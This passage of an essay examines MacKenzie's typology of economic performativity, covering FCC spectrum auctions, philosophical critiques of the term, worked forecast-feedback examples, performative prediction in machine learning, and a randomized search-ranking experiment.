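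The competing accounts agree on most of the facts. Companies hired game theorists, theory alone did not yield a design, and experimenters did much of the work of making one run. The accounts mainly disagree about why the FCC rejected package bids. Guala can point to the free-rider problem, which is a theoretical objection, and to the difficulty of computing the winners when bids overlap. But experiments are awkward evidence for his side, because they appeared to favour allowing package bids. One group of experimenters found that package bids increased efficiency and revenue, partly at the bidders' expense. Companies that expected to bid therefore had a reason to oppose package bids, whatever their merits.

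*FCC Auction Design*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem about the first 12 years of the auctions, attributes the FCC's continued reluctance both to the complexity of package bidding and to opposition from those who commented on the rules. Santos and Rodrigues also think economics and company interests may both have contributed. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion, but this is enough to rule out a simple account in which the FCC applied a theory.

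### Where the auctions belong in the typology

The auctions are plainly a case of generic performativity, because the FCC and the bidders both used game theory. By 2006 MacKenzie had become more cautious about claiming anything stronger. He cited Mirowski and Nik-Khah's work as suggesting that this use may have been an "empty gloss", with no effect.

Their own history suggests that "empty gloss" is too strong. Company interests may explain which proposal won, but not where the proposals came from, and nobody had run a simultaneous auction of this kind before. The experimenters' choices also became part of the working rules. If economists led the FCC to replace a list of public aims with a single test of efficiency, then economics also partly caused the agency's failure to spread licences widely. The case for effective performativity is therefore good for economics as a whole and strongest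 for experimental economics. It is weaker for game theory, because the companies might have obtained much the same rules by ordinary lobbying.

The case for Barnesian performativity is weak. No theory described an auction of many related licences, so there was no complete model that the market could come to resemble. The auctions can still be judged by whether licences went to the companies that valued them most, and Santos and Rodrigues take the bankruptcies, court battles and resales as signs that they did not. Resales alone are weak evidence, since a licence can change in value after an auction, but the defaults are harder to explain away.

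Guala's point about hired theorists doesn't settle the matter either. Large telecommunications companies could presumably calculate their interests before they hired anyone. They also used their theorists outside the auction. Milgrom, who was advising Pacific Bell, announced on CNN that the company expected to win the Californian licences and that its rivals would have the chance to become discouraged. A game theorist would recognise the tactic, but the auction's rules did not cover television interviews. Expert advice may have made the bidders more strategic and moved the contest further from the designers' plan.

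Mirowski and Nik-Khah have therefore applied MacKenzie's scheme more than they have refuted it. They found that theory was used in the auctions, with disputed effect, and they found no sign that a theory had come true. The scheme accommodates all three findings. They do refute Callon's stronger claim about the auctions.

Santos and Rodrigues think this argument has lasted because "performativity" is used in two senses. In the strong sense, economists make a theory true by building the world it describes. In the weak sense, economics only plays some part in building a market and helps people to calculate. Nik-Khah attacked the strong claim, while Guala's reply that theory "did play a role" defends something much weaker, so both can be right. Santos and Rodrigues argue that Callon moves between the two senses. On his account, fishing quotas turned Norwegian fishermen into the rational maximisers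 of economic theory, but the evidence shows only that the fishermen came to own quotas and had new calculations to make. MacKenzie's typology makes it easy to state the mistake, which is that Callon draws a Barnesian conclusion from evidence of generic performativity.

### Does the label explain anything?

Mirowski and Nik-Khah also make a broader complaint that does not depend on how the auctions are classified. They accuse Guala and Callon of relying on accounts that the successful economists had written or given in interviews, instead of following the work as it happened. Those accounts present officials, companies and economists as one team building a machine, and leave out the companies' power to block designs they disliked. Callon had also urged sociologists to stop criticising economists, but researchers who will not judge a theory cannot tell whether it worked or whether some people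 merely profited from saying it did. Calling the result "performative" then repeats the economists' success story in other words, and Mirowski and Nik-Khah suggest it may help hide the interests that decided the outcome.

This is a strong criticism of the early work on the auctions. It is less fair to MacKenzie's work on options, where he compared prices with the model and looked for other causes. Applying the Barnesian category requires judging how well a theory fits. The introduction to MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu's collection also tells researchers to ask whether something else produced the outcome whenever an appeal to economics seems to have succeeded. But these replies don't answer the criticism about power, because none of the four definitions mentions who gains. An auction could match its model perfectly and still favour the companies that had lobbied for that model.

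MacKenzie and Bamford have "some sympathy" with Mirowski, because studying only successful cases could encourage complacency about orthodox economics, with models seeming to "work" simply because they can change the world. They therefore emphasise counterperformativity, and they present both performativity and counterperformativity as supplements to political economy, not replacements for it. Their response addresses complacency better than interests, since an auction could fail the public without becoming any less like its model.

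Teppo Felin, a management scholar, raised a different objection in a blog post that Foss (2006) quoted in *Pomo Periscope VI*. Felin wrote that when a theory's predictions fail, supporters of performativity "simply" label the result counterperformativity, which is convenient for telling stories after the event. If they did this, no outcome could count against them. But by definition, a result is counterperformative only if using the model made it fit reality less well, and MacKenzie largely keeps to this definition in his book. Economists have found many share-price patterns that conflict with the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that prices reflect all available information. MacKenzie raised the possibility of counterperformativity for one of them, the rise in a share's price when it joins a leading index. Funds that track the index have to buy the share even without news about the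 company, and the hypothesis helped to inspire those funds. He did not extend the label to anomalies that the theory merely failed to predict.

Felin's objection is still partly justified, because the typology does not predict which effect a model will have. MacKenzie and Bamford say that how a model changes the world is "inherently unpredictable". Their three mechanisms of counterperformativity help somewhat, since one can see before a crash that a hedging method will make all its users sell as prices fall. But that prediction comes from knowing how the method works, and the category only names the result. Researchers could answer Felin better if they stated beforehand what they expected a model's use to do and what finding would show they were wrong.

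Healy worries instead about the weakest category, generic performativity. People make both economics and economies, so in a sense they "perform" both simply by taking part, but this is true of any social practice and tells us little. Generic performativity requires more than taking part, but it is still a very easy test to pass. This is harmless if researchers treat a generic case as the start of an inquiry, but not if they count it as support for the claim that economics remakes the world.

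Rilinger (2022), in *Conceptual limits of performativity*, regards the political critics and the students of performativity as complementary, since both accept that politics pervades the making of markets. He thinks both have neglected whether a design could have worked at all. He cites a 2009 paper by Felin and Nicolai Foss, among others, for the point that the performativity argument does not specify which theories can come true. Rilinger calls a design infeasible if it requires changes that designers usually cannot make, or several changes that they cannot make together. His example is the market for electricity transmission capacity that California created in the 1990s. Its designers could not satisfy all of the plan's assumptions at once, and the rules they built let traders manipulate the market, which contributed to the energy crisis of 2000–01. Rilinger's account explains the failure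 by a flaw in the design, which labelling the failure or listing the interested parties would not have identified.

Arguments about who employs market designers have continued. After the FCC's 2017 spectrum auction, the economist Glen Weyl pointed to academic and business ties between economists who helped design it and economists who helped private equity firms profit from it, according to ProMarket's *Was the 2017 FCC Spectrum Auction a Success or a Disappointing Failure* (2020). Nik-Khah's article *Platforming economics* (2025) extends the critique to economists who work with technology companies. These economists say they pursue efficiency and many other public goals, but Nik-Khah finds that they have offered to help platforms extend their control over markets, and doubts that this benefits everyone. Roth (2025), a prominent market designer, reprinted the article's abstract under the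 question "Is market design insidious?" and called it a conversation worth having.

Platform designers also have more control than the FCC did. The FCC had to bargain with companies over its rules and could not control what they did outside the auction. A platform's owner can write the rules into software and, as Rilinger notes, can even limit what traders know about one another so that they decide in isolation, as some models assume. Barnesian performativity may therefore be easier to achieve on a platform than in the spectrum auctions, but a close fit between market and model would still not answer Nik-Khah's question about who benefits.

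## Conceptual analysis, formal models and an experiment

The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to the word "performative" itself, whereas Mirowski and Nik-Khah object to what it can hide. In ordinary circumstances, to say "I promise to pay you 100 euros tomorrow" is to make a promise. Mäki calls this relation constitutive, because saying the words is what promising consists in, not something that causes it. A pricing model affects a market causally. People have to learn it, calculate with it, win over their colleagues and trade, and prices change as a result. MacKenzie's definitions all concern the *use* of economics and its causal effects, so Mäki concludes that none of the categories is performative in Austin's sense.

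### Promises and prices

Austin had terms for this difference. Making a threat *in* saying "I'd shoot you" is an illocutionary act, and alarming the listener *by* saying it is a perlocutionary act. The threat is complete once the words are spoken, but the alarm may not follow. For Mäki, a model's influence on prices is like the alarm. Mäki adds that a promise of 100 euros is not a promise of 75, whereas Barnesian performativity requires only that a market become *more* like its model.

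Mäki accepts that markets are full of genuine performatives. A trader who answers an offer with "done" has thereby made a deal. But Mäki objects that using one word for both such utterances and the long causal chain around them makes the two harder to tell apart. Mäki also points out that engineers use physics to build bridges, so by MacKenzie's definitions physics would "perform" bridges. This objection is fair against generic and effective performativity, which would cover engineering if they weren't limited to economics. It works less well against Barnesian performativity, because building a bridge doesn't make the laws of mechanics more accurate.

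In 2018 MacKenzie and Bamford replied that they agreed entirely with the critics' central point. They wrote that traders who use the Black–Scholes model are not like a medieval monarch who makes someone an outlaw by saying so. For example, the model assumes that trading is free, and publishing it did not make that true. MacKenzie and Bamford kept the word "performativity" but described their work as historical social science, whose causal claims are bound to be somewhat tentative.

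The concession does not affect the evidence from option prices, but it fits poorly with the label "Barnesian". Being an outlaw, one of Barnes's own examples, consists in being treated as one. The fit between option prices and a formula does not consist in traders' believing that it exists, since every trader in Chicago could have believed that prices matched the model while the records showed that they did not.

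The label "Barnesian" is still partly apt because Barnes's examples also involve causal feedback, and traders' use of a model can reinforce itself in a similar way. A few links in the options case were even constitutive. Some traders quoted prices straight from Black's sheets, and a trader who calls out a price thereby offers to trade at it. "Barnesian" is a defensible name for the feedback, as long as nobody infers that a model's accuracy is a matter of convention.

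Ortmann thinks Mäki reads Austin too narrowly. Austin began by separating describing something from doing something with words, then gave up the division, because even someone who says "the door is open" is doing something, such as informing or reminding. Perlocutionary effects are also among the things people do with words, so calling them performative is consistent with Austin's theory. Ortmann also cites Francesco Guala and Mickey Peled, who argue that Mäki's constitutive relations depend on causal ones.

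Ortmann's alternative has three categories, each contained in the one before. A claim or model is *generically* performative if spreading it has any effect on the world. It is *reflexively* performative if it changes what it describes in a way that affects its own accuracy. It is *constitutively* performative if it creates what it refers to, as "I resign" does. Reclassifying Pluto had no effect on Pluto, so it was only generically performative. An economist who starts a bank run by calling a bank unstable has made a reflexively performative claim.

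Ortmann's scheme is tidier than MacKenzie's and has a separate category for Mäki's promises. But it puts Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity in one category, and it has no separate category for effects on a market that don't change the model's accuracy. For example, the model changed how a market worked when O'Connor and Associates used implied volatility to coordinate its traders, but Ortmann's scheme would put this in the same category as the renaming of Pluto.

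Ortmann more usefully asks what a model refers to. One could read Black–Scholes as a conditional claim that a certain price would be rational *if* certain assumptions held. Nothing traders do can make this claim more or less true, just as a doctor's statement that exercise would prolong a patient's life stays true if the patient never exercises. Black and Scholes themselves moved between this reading and treating the model as a description of actual prices. So anyone who calls a model Barnesian first has to say which claim about the market is supposed to have become more accurate.

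### A forecast that moves a price

If a model's influence is causal, we can write the outcome as a function of the model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that next month's price for a commodity will be $18 plus half of what traders expect it to be. Without a published forecast, traders expect $24, so the price is $30. If an agency publishes a forecast *f* and traders believe it, the price becomes 18 + 0.5*f*.

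| Forecast | Price without it | Price with it in use | Error without use | Error in use | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $30 | $30 | $6 | $6 | Generic only |
| $32 | $30 | $34 | $2 | $2 | Effective only |
| $36 | $30 | $36 | $6 | $0 | Barnesian |
| $30 | $30 | $33 | $0 | $3 | Counterperformative |

The $24 forecast only repeats what traders already believed, so using it changes nothing. Using the $32 forecast raises the price by $4, but this leaves the forecast $2 too low instead of $2 too high. The $36 forecast would have been wrong if the agency had not released it, and comes true because traders act on it. The $30 forecast would have been exactly right if the agency had not released it.

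Traders respond by the same rule in every row, so the category depends on the forecast as well as the market. Every forecast between $24 and $32 is counterperformative, and every forecast below $24 or above $32 is Barnesian, even if it is a very bad one. A forecast of $60, for example, produces a price of $48, which cuts the error from $30 to $12. The equation includes no penalty for traders who believe a bad forecast, whereas MacKenzie argued that traders who used arbitrary option formulas would lose money. Felin objects that the labels are applied only after the event. Anyone who knew the equation could apply them beforehand, but researchers rarely know it.

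Whether a modelled forecast is Barnesian or counterperformative depends largely on the equation chosen for its effect. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) models an event whose probability becomes a weighted average of the forecast and what the probability would otherwise have been. Averaging moves the probability towards the forecast, so any mistaken forecast with some influence is Barnesian. Chan also considers a rule under which confident forecasts push the probability towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. If the candidate's chance was 80 per cent, a forecast of 90 per cent lowers it to about 61 per cent, which is counterperformative.

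### Performative prediction

Economists worried about forecasts that affect what they predict long before MacKenzie. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people would react to any authoritative forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some forecast will still come true when published if the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain why with a drawing of a square that has forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side. A line drawn from the left edge to the right, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

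Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. Their term covers cases in which deploying a predictive model changes the data it is meant to predict. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss, or penalty for error, on that data:

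PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ, using a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, with figures chosen for simplicity, that the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because heads then comes up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is about 83 per cent, although heads then comes up only about 77 per cent of the time. Exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error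 slightly more than the exaggeration increases it. The average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. If the agency in the commodity example starts with a forecast of $30, it observes a price of $33 and adopts that as its next forecast. The next two prices are $34.50 and $35.25, and the price keeps approaching $36, with the gap halving each time.

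Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to each new model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model's parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss can respond to changes in the data or the model. In the commodity example, with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so retraining converges. If each extra dollar of forecast raised the price by $1.50, the forecasts would move further from the stable one with each revision. There may also be no stable model. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining switches between 0 and 1 forever.

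### Stability without Barnesian performativity

The $36 forecast is both stable and Barnesian, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. Retraining moves the model towards the world, whereas performativity is Barnesian when using a fixed model moves the world towards the model. The agency's original $30 forecast was counterperformative, and retraining didn't change that, because the agency only replaced it with another forecast.

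Stability also requires no comparison with a world without the model, whereas effective performativity is a claim about the effect of deploying the model. If the price were $30 whatever anyone predicted, a $30 forecast would be stable even though using it had no effect. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case in which nobody deploys a model, so their framework cannot define the effect of deployment.

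A Barnesian forecast does not have to be stable either. A forecast of $40 yields a price of $38 and cuts the error from $10 to $2, but the agency would still revise it. A model can also be both stable and counterperformative. Suppose the price would be exactly $36 if nobody saw the forecast, but publishing a $36 forecast unsettles traders, and the price becomes either $26 or $46 with equal probability. The forecast that minimises squared error is still $36, but publishing it raises the error from zero to $10. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it.

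### MacKenzie's terms in recent work

Researchers in this newer field use the older vocabulary inconsistently. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces "performativity" to utterances such as "I promise" and then applies the word to shifts in data caused by a model. Mäki objects to using the word for both, though the mathematics does not depend on the name.

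Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, adopt MacKenzie's Barnesian definition as the "pure" form of performativity. They study dealers who continuously offer to buy and sell an asset. In their equation, the price moves randomly but is also pulled towards the value implied by the dominant trading model. They show that a dealer who knows about this pull can profit from those who don't, and they test their strategies in simulations. Because they assume the pull exists, their results show what would follow from Barnesian performativity but not whether it occurs in any real market.

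De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) claim in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that deployed machine-learning systems show "at least effective performativity". Their examples make this plausible for many systems, such as scores that rank cases for a prosecutor's office to pursue. The claim is too strong in general, because officials may ignore a score or use it to justify what they would have done anyway. De Unánue and Sobrino also say that once a model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If so, their claim needs support from another comparison, such as between offices that adopt the system at different times.

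In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) instead use the terms self-fulfilling and self-negating loops. A hospital may prevent patients from returning by giving extra care to those whom a model marks as likely to return. In MacKenzie's terms this is counterperformative, since it makes the model's predictions less accurate. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, and the patient dies as a result, the model looks more accurate.

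Good predictions after deployment are therefore little evidence of how a model has affected outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) goes further, showing that a predictor can shape the data even when no efficient computation can distinguish its predictions from the true outcomes. Detecting a model's effect requires some variation in the predictions that does not depend on the cases themselves.

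Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose to create that variation by assigning yes-or-no predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. By their formula, detecting a difference between outcome rates of 50 and 60 per cent takes at least about 190 cases in each group, and detecting one between 50 and 51 per cent takes about 19,200. They call effects too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". Because they test only whether the two groups differ, a positive result is evidence that predictions affect outcomes, which is close to effective performativity. It does not show that any particular model became more accurate through use. Random predictions are also hard to justify where a wrong one could deprive a patient of treatment.

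### Rearranging search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment of this general kind in a paper named after MacKenzie's book, *An engine not a camera*. They wanted to measure how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging results. That question was central to the European Commission's case against Google, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

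They built a browser extension that intercepted each search results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension chose at random between the original page and one of six altered versions. Three versions swapped two of the top three ordinary results, two hid shopping boxes or advertisements, and one combined hiding with a swap. Repeating a search did not change the version a user saw. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants. The analysis used 45,625 of them. It excluded, among others, clicks from each participant's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour. Almost 99 per cent of the clicks were on Google.

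Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, and moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where shopping boxes naturally appeared, a one-place drop combined with boxes and advertisements above the results cut its clicks by 66 per cent. The researchers recruited participants personally, so the sample does not represent all users, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a two-place drop.

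Because people were randomly assigned to pages, the experiment is strong evidence that the order of results affects clicks. If we extend MacKenzie's term from economics to search rankings, the experiment establishes effective performativity. However, it compares different orders rather than a ranking with no ranking, since some result has to come first.

The experiment can support a Barnesian claim only if someone first specifies what a ranking predicts. Suppose each ranking predicts that its top result will get the most clicks. The first result did so in Google's original order, and the second did when the extension moved it to the top. The altered ranking's prediction was therefore false while people saw Google's order and became true once they saw the altered one, which is Barnesian performativity relative to Google's order. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings as close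 to performatively stable because whatever came first drew the most clicks. Yet the rankings were not equally good. Google's original first result drew more clicks in the top place than the other results did when they appeared there, which suggests that it was more relevant.

The design assumes that the page one person sees does not affect other searches. This holds reasonably well for search, but it would fail on an options exchange. If researchers gave a pricing model to a random half of the traders, those traders' deals would change the prices facing the other half, so no group would show what the market was like without the model.
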